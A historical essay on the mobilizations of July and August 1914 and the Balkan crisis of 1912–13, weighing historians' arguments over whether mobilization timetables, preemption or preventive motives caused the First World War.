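The government also had to consider whether its reservists would come. It had 880,000 men in barracks and needed about 2.9 million more to leave their homes. Trade unions and Socialists had planned a general strike against mobilization, and the interior ministry kept a list, the Carnet B, of some 2,500 people it might arrest. After a nationalist murdered the Socialist leader Jean Jaurès on 31 July, the unions and the Socialists rallied to the government, and the interior minister told his prefects not to use the list. The historian Jean-Jacques Becker found that most people met the mobilization with surprise and sadness, but accepted it because they believed that a peaceful France had to defend itself against German aggression. Fewer of them might have believed this if France had mobilized on 30 July, before any German ultimatum.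 Joffre's calculation left out this possible effect on the reservists' willingness to serve.

French restraint was limited, and the cabinet was strictest about the steps that foreigners and French voters could see. The army had started pre-mobilization measures on 25 July and extended them on each of the next two days. Its standing instructions for such a period closely resembled Russia's, and like them included calling up some reservists for "exercises". France tried to hide its preparations, and Van Evera estimates that the Germans learned of them about two days late. France was also encouraging Russia's preparations.

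### The orders of 1 August

The French government ordered general mobilization at 3.45 p.m. on 1 August. The telegram left Paris at 3.55, and by 4 p.m. the first poster was up near the Place de la Concorde. The Kaiser signed the German order at about 5 p.m. Berlin time, which was 4 p.m. in Paris, about fifteen minutes after the French decision. Neither government can have been responding to the other's order, and both made 2 August the first day of mobilization.

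France therefore waited for Germany to make the first threat, but not for it to mobilize first. At 7 p.m. on 31 July the German ambassador, Wilhelm von Schoen, asked Prime Minister René Viviani whether France would stay neutral. Viviani asked for time, and at 11 the next morning he replied that France would be guided by its interests. Van Evera writes that France held back full mobilization until Germany's ultimatums had put the onus on Germany.

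In his proclamation, Poincaré told the public that "mobilization is not war", the opposite of what Boisdeffre had told the Tsar in 1892. For France the statement was technically true, because Plan XVII did not require the army to cross a frontier in its first days.

If the cabinet had agreed on 31 July to mobilize, the first day of mobilization would have been 1 August, so its last refusal delayed Joffre by one day. The retreat he had predicted did not follow, because the Germans began on the same day as the French. The cabinet could not have known this, and its refusal would have looked reckless if Joffre had been right about secret German mobilization.

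### The British fleet

Britain was lucky to have a head start at sea. The Royal Navy had held a test mobilization that summer, followed by exercises, and its ships were dispersing when the government stopped them on 27 July. At 5 p.m. the next day, the government sent the First Fleet to its preliminary war station in the north. On 29 July it recalled officers and men of the regular army from leave and manned the coast defences.

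Winston Churchill, First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted news of the fleet to spread. According to *July Crisis*, he argued that it might deter war and help persuade Germany to put pressure on Austria-Hungary. Russia had hidden its first preparations that same week to give its army more time. Britain lost nothing by being open, because the ships were already manned and a fleet could not invade Germany. But the news seems to have had little effect by itself. Bethmann changed course only after Grey warned on 29 July that Britain might fight.

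### A timetable tied to France

Britain had no binding obligation to send troops, but the British and French staffs had planned how to send them. They assumed that the two armies would mobilize together and that British advance parties and stores would begin to move on the first day. Britain would send six infantry divisions, or four if it could not spare six, with a cavalry division and an extra cavalry brigade. This force would gather between Avesnes and Le Cateau in northern France and be ready to advance on the fifteenth day after the order.

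When France mobilized on 1 August without Britain, the British General Staff looked for ways to limit the damage. It suggested warning the advance parties at once so that they could leave as soon as an order came. It also wanted to secure the railways to the ports, but the units responsible for this, from Britain's part-time Territorial Force, were about to leave for summer camps.

The government at first refused to cancel the camps. In Edmonds's account, ministers thought that cancelling them would look as threatening as mobilization itself and might destroy the last hope of peace, which Grey was still pursuing. They agreed to cancel them at 2 p.m. on 2 August, when many units were already on the move. That day they also promised France that the fleet would protect its coasts and shipping if German ships came to attack them, but they would commit to nothing more without consulting Parliament.

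Grey spoke to the House of Commons on 3 August. Members applauded him for not having committed the country to fight over Serbia, and grew enthusiastic when he said Britain would stand by Belgium. Full details of the German demand on Belgium reached the House that evening. Britain ordered its army to mobilize at 4 p.m. on 4 August. The first day of mobilization was 5 August, three days after France's.

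Edmonds writes that the government thought it had gained more than it lost, because the delay secured near-unanimity at home and the goodwill of neutral countries. As an official historian, he had reason to present the delay as a deliberate trade-off. The cabinet may have had less choice, since it could not have counted on the same support in Parliament before Germany threatened Belgium. Either way, it waited knowing that the delay would upset the timetable.

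### What the British delay cost

The August bank holiday and the half-finished Territorial movements had disrupted the railways, so the British cabinet put off the main embarkation until 9 August. Ministers and commanders spent 5 and 6 August deciding where the army should go. They considered Antwerp, and some officers wanted to assemble no further forward than Amiens, but they left the choice to the French. They also decided to send only four infantry divisions at first.

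Joffre asked for at least one division as quickly as possible. Lord Kitchener, the new war minister, refused because any change to the transport plan would cause confusion and, in the end, delay. Moltke had given the Kaiser much the same answer. Yet the British plan had just absorbed a postponement and the loss of two divisions. Dropping units or starting later does not change the order of the remaining trains and ships, but moving one division to the front does.

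Once it began, the movement went smoothly. The railways ran 1,800 special trains in the five busiest days. On the busiest day, eighty trains, about a division's worth, arrived at Southampton Docks. An average of thirteen ships sailed each day. The planners made each trainload a complete unit with its own transport, so that it could go straight from the ship to a camp or another train. Derrick writes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* that the French railways carried some 115,000 British troops onwards to the front.

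In a dispatch printed by The New York Times (1915), the British commander, Sir John French, reported that the concentration of his force was practically complete on the evening of 21 August. If Britain had ordered mobilization on 1 August and kept to its original scheme, the force would have been ready on 16 August. Three of the five lost days came from the later order, and the postponed embarkation probably accounts for the other two.

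An official French review of the campaign, reprinted in *Primary Documents*, lists the slow British start among the reasons for the French failures at the end of August. French headquarters had an interest in blaming something other than its own plan, but Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, also thought the timing of Britain's arrival mattered. He complained after the war that German diplomats had given Britain too much warning, and that delaying the expeditionary force by "only a few days" could have been of the greatest importance. The Belgian defence of Liège made up some of the lost time. Edmonds estimates that it gained the Allies four or five days, though this is generous, since the German armies were still assembling for much of that time.

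Britain itself lost no territory by waiting. Joffre could measure a day's delay in kilometres of France, but the Channel and a fleet already at its war stations protected Britain while its cabinet argued. The economist Thomas Schelling later explored this difference between islands and continental states. Kitchener still worried that the Germans might land while the army was crossing to France, so he sent brigades to Edinburgh, York and Cromer. Those troops came from the two divisions he kept at home, so this precaution also left France with fewer British soldiers in August.

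## The crisis of 1912–13: mobilization without war

In the winter of 1912–13, Russia and Austria-Hungary kept strengthened armies on either side of the Galician border. Neither attacked, and in March 1913 they agreed to send the extra men home. The alliances were the same as in 1914, and Sazonov and Berchtold were already foreign ministers. Readying armies was therefore not enough by itself to cause a war.

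### The quarrel over a Serbian port

In October 1912 Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire and quickly took most of its European territory. Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, where their government wanted a port. According to Rauchensteiner's history on Austria-Forum, Austria-Hungary decided at a series of conferences in Vienna in October to take military measures only if Serbia or a major power settled on that coast. Vienna feared, among other things, that Russia might use a Serbian port as a naval base. It wanted an autonomous Albania to keep Serbia away from the sea.

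Accounts of Russian policy differ, partly because the policy kept changing. Rauchensteiner writes that Russia dismissed Serbia's hopes of help, although the Russian envoy in Belgrade exceeded his instructions and hinted at support in a war with Austria-Hungary. But on 13 November Sazonov told the British ambassador that Serbia's claim to a port was legitimate and must be satisfied. On 25 November he accepted neutral Albanian ports under an international guarantee instead. He hesitated again the next day, and a British Foreign Office official called him "a sad wobbler".

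### Three quarters of a million extra men

Russia began in September with a trial mobilization, calling up reservists to test its arrangements. Rauchensteiner thinks the main aim was to intimidate Austria-Hungary. Russia then kept its oldest conscripts in service when they were due to go home, which by Stevenson's figures added 350,000 men to the standing army. A conscript army is normally weakest in early winter, when the trained men have just left and their replacements have barely begun training. Keeping the older men let Russia avoid this gap without ordering mobilization.

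Austria-Hungary also stopped short of mobilization, but it reinforced its corps in Galicia and then those in the south. On 7 December Emperor Franz Joseph agreed to ready the two corps in Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia. According to Rauchensteiner on Austria-Forum, this raised their strength from 40,000 men to 100,000.

Stevenson estimates that by early 1913 Europe's armies were nearly 750,000 men above their normal peacetime strength. The Russian conscripts and the reinforcements in Bosnia account for about 410,000 of them.

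Some in Vienna wanted to go further. Conrad returned as chief of the General Staff in December, a year after losing the post, but was disappointed when the Emperor refused any more military steps. Josef Redlich, a Viennese law professor, complained that the Emperor lacked even the courage to let others die for him. On 24 December Potiorek, then governor of Bosnia, asked to call up reservists for his two corps. Conrad, the war minister and the minister responsible for Bosnia supported him, but Berchtold blocked the request.

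Germany also discouraged Austria-Hungary from going further. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the German foreign secretary, said that Germany had brought its ally to reason and saved the peace. But he was praising his own work, and Berchtold and the Emperor seem to have needed little persuading.

### Kokovtsov stops a partial mobilization

Russia prepared but did not take the most dangerous step, a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. By 22 November the staff had drafted the telegrams for it. War Minister Sukhomlinov wanted to send them, and Tsar Nicholas agreed but decided to consult a few senior ministers first.

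Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister and finance minister, described the meeting in memoirs he published in exile. By his account, the Tsar explained that the order would cover the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district, with preparations in Odessa, and that nobody was thinking of measures against Germany. Kokovtsov answered that whatever Russia called the measures, its opponents would treat them as a mobilization and respond with war, and that Germany would have to stand by its ally. Sazonov supported him and added that Russia had no right to act without first consulting France.

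Kokovtsov then suggested that the Tsar instead use the crown's legal power to keep the oldest conscripts in service for another six months. This would strengthen the army by about a quarter without a mobilization order. The Tsar agreed and cancelled the telegrams.

Kokovtsov had reason to exaggerate his own role, and the date of the meeting is uncertain. He places it on 23 November, but the historian Bruce Menning has since moved it to 24 December. If it took place in November, Kokovtsov stopped the mobilization while Sazonov was still insisting on the port. If it took place in December, Sazonov had already given up the main point in dispute, so the danger was smaller, and Kokovtsov was probably proposing to extend a measure Russia had already taken. Historians generally accept that the Tsar and his war minister favoured partial mobilization and that the Tsar dropped it after Kokovtsov objected.

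Kokovtsov, a civilian, objected on political grounds. He argued that even a technically perfect partial mobilization would bring in Germany, whereas the staff officers of July 1914 worried about railway timetables. By 1914 Sazonov had changed sides and was arguing for partial mobilization.

### How the two sides stood down

Ambassadors of the great powers met in London from 17 December to settle Albania's borders, but the armies in Galicia stayed at their increased strength. Keeping them there was expensive, but each side had a reason not to reduce its forces first. Russia had more to lose from a one-sided reduction because its released conscripts would have to travel much further than Austria-Hungary's to rejoin their units.

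In February 1913 Franz Joseph sent Prince Gottfried Hohenlohe, a former military attaché whom the Tsar liked, to St Petersburg with a personal letter. The talks that followed led to an announcement on 11 March that Austria-Hungary would reduce its units in Galicia to near their normal strength and Russia would release the conscripts it had kept back. The two governments had therefore agreed to step back together so that neither gave the other a head start, which they failed to do in 1914. They had weeks to reach this agreement, and no army was on the move.

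The agreement did not cover the south, where Austria-Hungary kept its reinforcements facing Serbia and Montenegro. In April Montenegro captured Scutari, a town the ambassadors had assigned to Albania. Austria-Hungary threatened war and took mobilization measures along the Montenegrin border. Montenegro gave up the town in early May, so the Austro-Hungarian troops in the south could stand down too.

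### Why 1914 and not before

In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), the political scientist Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan compared the July crisis with three earlier Balkan crises: the winter dispute over the port, the dispute over Scutari, and another in October 1913, when Austria-Hungary forced Serbian troops out of Albanian territory with an ultimatum. All three involved the same powers as the July crisis, under broadly similar conditions, and none led to a great-power war. Levy and Mulligan reason that causes that were present throughout or changed only slowly cannot explain why war came in 1914 and not earlier, so they look for what had changed.

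Levy and Mulligan find part of the answer in the Balkans. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory by the end of 1913, so Austria-Hungary had more to fear from it. Bulgaria had fallen out with its allies and drifted away from Russia, which left Serbia as Russia's main partner in the region and made it harder for Russia to abandon. The other part is the death of Franz Ferdinand, whom they regard as the strongest advocate of peace in Vienna. His assassination by Princip therefore gave the war party its grievance and removed its most powerful opponent.

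The winter crisis supports only part of this. Franz Ferdinand usually opposed war with Serbia because he expected it to bring war with Russia. But Clark describes a meeting on 11 December 1912 at which the archduke briefly argued for military action, then backed down when Berchtold disagreed. Berchtold and the Emperor kept Austria-Hungary out of war that month, and both were still in office in July 1914, so the assassination must have changed their minds as well as silencing Franz Ferdinand. His absence probably mattered more because of what he might have done in July, when Tisza was the only important opponent of immediate war, than because of his role in December 1912.

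Two others were also gone by July 1914. Kiderlen had died at the end of 1912, and Kokovtsov had lost his office early in 1914. We cannot know whether Kokovtsov would have stopped a second partial mobilization, but nobody in the cabinet that met on 24 July made his argument with the same success.

Other historians explain the peace of 1912 by deterrence. John Röhl, a biographer of Kaiser Wilhelm, argued in a discussion on the Cambridge Blog that the powers came closer to war that winter than most historians realize. In his view, Germany had already decided to support Austria-Hungary, and only the threat of British intervention held it back. Britain gave that warning in the first days of December, and on 8 December the angry Kaiser called his military chiefs to a meeting now known as the War Council. The timing is a problem for Röhl's argument, because Sazonov had dropped his demand for a port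 about ten days earlier, so the most dangerous part of the crisis was over before the British warning could take effect. Rauchensteiner quotes an American historian who thought the War Council almost meaningless chatter compared with the discussions in Vienna at the time.

Still, Röhl's explanation fits a difference in timing between the two crises. In 1912 the British warning reached Berlin before Austria-Hungary had attacked anyone. In 1914 Grey gave his warning on 29 July, a day after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and Bethmann changed course too late to restrain Vienna.

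Copeland argues in Jervis and colleagues that Germany wanted to fight in July 1914 before Russia grew too strong. Russia was weaker in 1912, so a defender of this view has to explain why Germany held back then. They could say that Germany was waiting for a better moment, and point to the War Council, where Moltke wanted war soon but Tirpitz asked for another year and a half to prepare the navy. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because German restraint and German aggression both count as evidence for it.

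Levy and Mulligan's account is stronger on this point because it does not require Germany to have had a fixed plan, and it also fits Austria-Hungary's actions. In all three earlier crises, Vienna wanted something that Serbia or Montenegro could give up without losing its independence, such as a port or a town. In July 1914, Vienna wrote its ultimatum expecting Serbia to refuse it, and then declared war. Russia could accept a compromise over a port more easily than the defeat of Serbia.

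The evidence on France is less clear. Rauchensteiner writes that Britain and France both declared in 1912 that they would not go to war just because Austria-Hungary wanted to keep Serbia from the sea. Clark thinks that the French government gave Russia new encouragement that same autumn and extended the alliance to Balkan quarrels it had not previously covered. Both may be right, since a government can tell Serbia to expect no help while promising its ally support if Germany attacks. Stevenson (2020), in *The Cumulative Breakdown of Peace by 1914*, an extract from a 1997 article, writes that by 1914 both alliances had become willing to risk a general war and, if necessary, to accept one. If that willingness was still growing in 1912, it is one of the changes that Levy and Mulligan's comparison is designed to find.

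### What the comparison can test

The winter of 1912–13 is a counterexample to the claim that readying armies is enough to cause war. Two hostile powers kept hundreds of thousands of extra men in uniform for months, and fear of an imminent attack did not lead either to strike first. At that level of readiness, the crisis was stable enough for diplomats to work.

But neither side went as far as in 1914.

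| Step | 1912–13 | July and August 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra men or preparations near the frontiers | Russia and Austria-Hungary, for months | All the continental great powers at war, for days |
| Partial mobilization | Russia prepared one and cancelled it; Austria-Hungary took mobilization measures against Montenegro | Austria-Hungary against Serbia, then Russia against Austria-Hungary |
| General mobilization by a great power | None | Russia, Austria-Hungary, France and Germany |
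| German mobilization | None | Yes, with the invasion of Luxembourg and Belgium |
| Great-power attack on a Balkan state | None | Austria-Hungary on Serbia |

The 1912 crisis therefore did not test, and cannot refute, the narrower claim that Russian general mobilization would lead to war because Germany would have to respond by attacking in the west. Kokovtsov's argument suggests that he believed something like this, and the Tsar cancelled the telegrams after hearing him.

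The measures of 1912 were also much easier to sustain through a winter than a general mobilization would have been. The retained conscripts were already housed and fed in barracks and did not have to be moved by rail, so Russia could keep them another month for little more than their pay and food. A general mobilization would have taken millions of reservists from farms and factories and filled the railways with them.

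Germany's war plan also differed somewhat between the two crises. In the winter of 1912–13 Moltke had not yet dropped the eastern deployment, so Germany could, at least in theory, have mobilized against Russia without attacking France first. This weakens any argument that the timetables were constant and therefore cannot explain why only the second crisis led to war.

### What governments carried into July 1914

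Grey concluded from the crisis that the London conference had kept the peace, although it opened only after Sazonov had given way over the port. He proposed another conference in July 1914, and in 1915 he wrote to a friend that Germany's refusal had "decided the fate of peace or war for Europe". He also seems to have worried less about military preparations than he might have. Albertini criticized him for treating Russian mobilization as inevitable, which undercut the British ambassador's warning to Sazonov. The mistake was understandable after a winter in which armies had stood ready while diplomats negotiated.

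Vienna learned almost the opposite lesson, that threats worked better than conferences. The ambassadors had argued for months over Albania while Russia obstructed them, but Montenegro gave up Scutari under the threat of force, and Serbia left Albanian territory within days of the ultimatum of October 1913. This helps explain why Berchtold hurried in July 1914 to declare war before anyone could call another conference.

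The Russian army learned that it should start earlier next time, and the Period Preparatory to War allowed it to do so. Sazonov and his colleagues remembered that they had given way. Izvolsky, the ambassador in Paris and a former foreign minister, had warned that losing the port would be another humiliation for Russia.

The crisis also speeded up the arms race on land. According to Stevenson, it ended Hungarian resistance to a larger army and encouraged Germany to introduce its 1913 army law, to which France responded with three-year military service. The link with Russia's four-year programme of army expansion was less direct. Stevenson also detects a change of tone in confidential papers, as repeated alerts accustomed leaders to the idea of war. The German General Staff completed a paper on "the growing power of Russia" on 4 July 1914, and three days later the Russian legislature gave final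 approval to the expansion programme.

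## Did the race to mobilize cause the war?

In Russia, Germany, France and Britain, the generals wanted to move faster in the last days of peace than their governments let them. The Tsar recalled a mobilization order from the telegraph office, the Kaiser halted a division bound for Luxembourg, the French cabinet turned Joffre down twice, and the British cabinet mobilized its army three days after France. In Austria-Hungary, the foreign minister wanted to move quickly, but the army asked for two more weeks.

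Railway schedules do not seem to have dictated these decisions. Yet the Tsar held out for less than a day, and Bethmann stopped pressing Vienna after his generals told him that time was short. Historians still disagree about whether the fear of delay caused the war or only hurried governments that had other reasons to fight.

### War by timetable

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the idea its name in *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that statesmen had relied on their armies' plans to deter an enemy, and that the plans gave them no chance to reconsider once the call-up began. Tuchman had written a few years earlier that the leaders tried to back away "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

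The idea suited many people. David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that the nations had "slithered over the brink". Stephen Schuker, in Jervis and colleagues, writes that American strategists of the 1950s and 1960s liked the idea because they feared a nuclear war that nobody had chosen. That fear was one reason for the teletype "hotline" that linked Washington and Moscow from 1963.

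Taylor's best evidence comes from Germany, which had a single deployment plan and a chief of staff who refused to change it. The Russian staff's objections to partial mobilization also support his case. But Marc Trachtenberg has argued since 1991 that political leaders understood what mobilization would probably lead to and ordered it anyway. The British and German ambassadors had warned Sazonov before he asked the Tsar for general mobilization. Trachtenberg also points out that stories of lost control allow politicians in every country to escape blame.

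Copeland and Schuker reject most of Trachtenberg's 2017 essay, but they agree with him on this point. Copeland notes that negotiations were continuing in the final days of July and that leaders could have reached a settlement. Schuker examines each capital and finds that civilians or monarchs, not soldiers, made the final decision.

Their agreement refutes the simplest version of Taylor's argument but is less convincing for Germany, because for most of the crisis Bethmann probably did not know about the planned raid on Liège.

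### How much a day seemed to be worth

Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) attributes the rush to mobilize to a mistaken belief among soldiers and civilians across Europe that attackers had the advantage. The American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had all shown how effective entrenched riflemen were against attackers.

Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, tried to prove that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. His arithmetic is correct, but he did not account for the defenders lying in trenches while the attackers cross open ground.

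If attack is easy, a small lead in numbers can win a province, and a lead of a day or two is worth a serious risk. Moltke told Vienna on 30 July that every hour of delay made things worse because Russia was getting a head start. On 1 August Bethmann explained that if Germany fell behind, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy. A German military writer had claimed in 1898 that an army could hardly ever make up for a single lost day.

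Van Evera also estimates that a state could gain two to four days in all by moving just before a rival who was about to start, because it would be slightly ahead instead of slightly behind. The gain was limited because governments usually detected signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one or two days.

Van Evera tests whether the war was preemptive by asking why governments took five steps: Russia's preparatory measures, its partial mobilization, its general mobilization, France's preliminary measures, and the German attack on Liège. Governments tried to hide every step except the partial mobilization, which suggests that they thought they could gain a lead and benefit from it. The Russian and French steps helped bring on German mobilization, which meant war partly because of the attack on Liège. Van Evera concludes that the war was "in some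 modest measure preemptive".

The word "modest" is justified. Many of the alarming statements come from generals who were asking for orders and had good reason to exaggerate. Germany's behaviour is a bigger difficulty for the view that the race to mobilize caused the war. According to Copeland, Bethmann and Moltke together held back German mobilization until Russia had ordered its own, so that Russia would take the blame. The Prussian war ministry was "very indignant" about the lost day. France kept its troops ten kilometres from the frontier for a similar reason. Both governments gave up time to look like the victim, which they would hardly have done if they had believed that a day could decide the war.

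Russia fits Van Evera's argument better, because Sazonov's beliefs about secret mobilization gave him a reason to mobilize first on 30 July. His other motives, including concern for Russia's standing in the Balkans, had not changed overnight.

There is also evidence that German generals were less confident than the word "cult" implies. In 1905 Moltke expected a war with France alone to be a "long and tedious struggle". In 2007 the political scientist Keir Lieber used such evidence to argue that German leaders wanted a continental war and did not expect to win it quickly, so mistakes about the strength of the offensive could not explain the war. Jack Snyder, whose work on the offensive plans of 1914 appeared at about the same time as Van Evera's, replied in 2008 that this new history left the older explanation largely intact. He argued that German leaders acted because they feared their window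 of opportunity was closing, and that their offensive plans made that window seem important.

Snyder makes the stronger argument in this exchange. A general who fears a long war on two fronts has even more reason to care about the first six weeks, because they are his only chance to avoid one.

### A race measured in years

While the staffs counted the days needed to mobilize, German leaders were also watching Russia slowly regain its power. That power had collapsed after Japan defeated Russia in 1905, and for a few years Germany and Austria-Hungary were unusually safe. After 1909, good harvests filled the Russian treasury, and the government spent much of the money on its army.

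Stevenson thinks Russia's military reorganization of 1910 has the best claim to have started the land arms race. A new territorial system of mobilization let the army move more quickly from peacetime to wartime strength. Russia also moved most of its peacetime forces back from the tip of Poland, and its deployment plan that year was defensive, but leaders in Berlin and Vienna mostly noticed the faster mobilization.

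In 1912 Russia adopted a plan to invade Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time. In December 1913 it made a railway agreement with France that, by 1917–18, would let it carry its mobilized divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. If the journey took two weeks, this would save three or four days. That is about as much as Van Evera thinks a state could gain by acting before its rival, but Russia would have this advantage in every future crisis, without needing secrecy. The Great Programme, a four-year expansion that the Russian legislature approved in July 1914, was to enlarge the peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent.

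These changes directly threatened the German war plan, which required Germany to beat France before Russia was ready. Every railway line that Russia built in Poland left less time for the campaign in the west. The preventive and preemptive motives thus came from the same timetable. A German general could fear losing three days in July 1914 and three more by 1917, and the second fear made him less willing to accept the first loss.

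Germany had tried to keep up by giving the army priority over the navy in the winter of 1911–12 and passing army laws in 1912 and 1913. France, Austria-Hungary, Belgium and Russia passed laws of their own, and the military spending of the six great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913. But Germany had to pay for its 1913 law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes in parliament, and it would have struggled to finance another expansion.

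The summer of 1914 was a relatively good moment for the German army. Germany had largely completed its own expansion. France's three-year service law had temporarily weakened its army, because two thirds of the men in the ranks were new recruits. Belgium had not yet strengthened the garrison at Liège under its 1913 law.

German leaders said that the military balance was shifting against them. On 18 July Jagow, the foreign secretary, wrote to the ambassador in London that in a few years Russia would crush Germany by the number of its soldiers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk the fight if it came. After the war he recalled that Moltke had urged him in May 1914 to provoke a war soon. Jagow had good reason to blame Moltke, who was dead by then, so the letter of 18 July is the better evidence. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that the war had been "in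 a certain sense" preventive. Austria-Hungary's war minister, Krobatin, used the same reasoning in early July, when he told his colleagues that the balance of power could only get worse.

Stevenson compares 1914 with two earlier arms races. In July 1870 the military chiefs of Prussia and France told their governments that the army was ready. The elder Moltke thought the French would soon have more men and better weapons, and the French war minister feared that parliament would cut his budget, so both had reasons not to wait. Between 1887 and 1893, however, the continental armies expanded again but reached a fairly stable balance. Stevenson concludes that the arms race before 1914 was necessary but not sufficient for the war, and that an arms race is most dangerous when one side expects the other to overtake it soon.

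Schuker objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would attack. Lichnowsky raised the same objection at the time, answering Jagow that German generals had talked of a preventive war since Bismarck's day and that Russia had no motive to attack. This is a strong argument against the German decision, but it does not show that fear of Russia played no part in it. The historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte go further and deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war at all. Bethmann's later admission is hard to reconcile with their view, though he made it after three and a half years of a war that had gone badly.

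### Were France and Russia fighting a preventive war too?

Trachtenberg accepts that Germany's motive was partly preventive but finds similar thinking among its enemies. General Édouard de Castelnau, Joffre's deputy, wrote on 30 July 1914 that France would never find a better strategic occasion for war. On 6 August President Poincaré wrote in his diary that if Germany accepted an American offer of mediation, it would be the worst thing that could happen. He reasoned that France would have to make peace without a victory and would soon face new threats from a Germany as strong as ever.

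Schuker replies that Castelnau had no influence on policy. He also thinks it absurd that France, a largely agricultural country of 41 million people, would choose to attack Germany, an industrial one of 68 million. According to Schuker, Prime Minister Viviani cared so little about Serbia that he was ready to let Austria-Hungary have a limited military success there.

Copeland draws a more useful distinction between a government that could keep the peace but chooses war because the peace is weakening it, and one that believes war is coming anyway and wants to fight it with its allies beside it. Only the first is fighting a preventive war in his sense. France and Russia had good reason to wait until 1917, when the Russian railways and army would be stronger. Most of the French statements that Trachtenberg quotes date from the very end of July or later, when war already looked unavoidable, and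 Poincaré wrote his diary entry three days after Germany had declared war on France.

According to Russia's ambassador in Paris, Poincaré said in October 1912 that he was "not afraid" of the idea of starting a war under certain circumstances. But France did not start one that winter, and in July 1914 Castelnau privately thought the army would be technically better prepared in another year. The comparison with Germany shows that French leaders were willing to fight, but not that they preferred war to the peace they had in June.

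### What Germany wanted

The case that Germany deliberately chose war began with Fritz Fischer's books of 1961 and 1969. Fischer argued that the Kaiser's War Council of December 1912 had in effect decided on a war, and that Germany used the Sarajevo murders to start it while making Russia look like the aggressor.

Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's references and found them weak. Fischer cited a memorandum by Bethmann of 14 December 1912 as evidence that the chancellor wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for war. In it, Bethmann wrote that the army's and navy's proposals seemed at first glance "entirely unfeasible", and he forbade any press campaign for them. Schuker answers that Bethmann had grown used to the prospect of war and that the rest of the dispute is about wording. Trachtenberg is right about this document. Fischer himself said in 1988 that he had never claimed the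 war was planned long in advance, although most of his readers thought he had.

Copeland, whose version does not need a plan from 1912, asks how each government ranked the possible outcomes in the summer of 1914: the existing peace, a negotiated settlement, a local war in the Balkans, and a continental war with or without its allies. Jack Levy introduced this method in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990–91). In Levy's account, every great power preferred a negotiated settlement to a world war. Alliances, war plans and domestic politics then narrowed the choices at each step, he argues, and German leaders took great risks because they expected Britain to stay out.

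| Account | Germany's order of preference, best outcome first |
|---|---|
| Trachtenberg, as Copeland sets out his view | Local war, negotiated peace, existing peace, continental war |
| Levy | Local war, continental war, negotiated peace, world war |
| Van Evera | Continental war ahead of the existing peace, if Austria-Hungary joined and Germany had a good pretext; world war behind it |
| Copeland | Continental war with allies, local war, negotiated peace, existing peace, continental war without allies |

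These accounts differ mainly over whether Germany wanted a continental war against France and Russia. In Trachtenberg's account, Germany was willing to risk such a war to get something else, as in a game of chicken. In Copeland's, Germany wanted the war itself and would have been disappointed by a settlement.

Copeland relies heavily on the German declaration of war on Russia on 1 August. Germany expected no serious fighting with Russia for weeks, so it had no military reason to declare war that day. He thinks Bethmann declared war then to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching an agreement. A German official reportedly admitted on 31 July that his government feared only that Russia would back down. When the Kaiser wanted to call off the attack in the west on 1 August, Moltke exclaimed that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

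This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The British ambassador in St Petersburg, who published the official's remark in his memoirs, heard it through a third person. Moltke spoke in exasperation, when he thought the Kaiser was about to wreck his army. There is also a simpler explanation for the declaration of war: Germany's only plan required it to attack France within days, and a war with Russia was its reason for doing so. Bethmann's own explanation was that international law required a declaration before an attack. Copeland dismisses this on the grounds that Germany invaded Belgium "unannounced", but Germany had sent Belgium an ultimatum on 2 August and declared war on France on the 3rd, a day before its troops crossed the Belgian border.

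Bethmann's appeals to Vienna on 30 July are also a problem for Copeland, but Levy and Van Evera can explain them. Both rank a world war below peace in Germany's preferences, and Grey's warning had just made a world war the likely outcome instead of a continental one. Their rankings fit both Germany's recklessness in early July and its alarm at the end of the month.

### Preparations that started the bargaining and ended it

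For most of July, Germany saw little need to seek a settlement because it thought Russia was bluffing. A senior official in the German foreign office said around 18 July that Russia liked to threaten with its sword but not to draw it for others. Even on 30 July, according to a Bavarian diplomat, Bethmann was unsure whether the Russian and French measures were serious.

Trachtenberg argues that Russia's preparations changed this. Because they were expensive and risky, they were better evidence of Russia's intentions than another diplomatic note. He thinks Bethmann gave up his hard line when he learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered partial mobilization. Britain became more active at the same time. Grey told Germany that mediation could win Austria-Hungary "every possible satisfaction", with Serbia punished and Russia consenting. On 31 July he went further, saying that if France and Russia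 rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences.

Grey made that offer too late. Russia's general mobilization had already threatened the German war plan, and Berlin was preparing its ultimatums. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey had probably not even drafted his telegram when news of the mobilization reached Berlin.

Trachtenberg largely agrees that mobilization cut short a negotiation that would otherwise have succeeded, but he adds that the governments had begun to negotiate seriously only when the armies made war look likely. If Russia had done nothing, Germany would have had less reason to talk. Military measures gave a rival a reason to bargain but also left it less time to do so. They could also lead Germany to conclude that a Russia this hostile now would be worse when it was stronger, and that it might be better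 to fight at once. A mobilization could therefore set off a preventive war as well as a preemptive one. Bethmann felt both pressures on the night of 29–30 July.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends partly on an uncertain sequence of events. Grey's warning, which was only a conversation between diplomats, reached Berlin on the same day as the news of Russia's partial mobilization. If the warning moved Bethmann, Germany might still have been willing to negotiate had Russia done less.

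More time might not have produced an agreement. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any government gave to the terms. Austria-Hungary wanted full satisfaction, Russia wanted Serbia's sovereignty respected, and nobody had worked out how to provide both. A halt in Belgrade might have given diplomats a few weeks to try, but on Copeland's account, Germany would not have wanted them to succeed.

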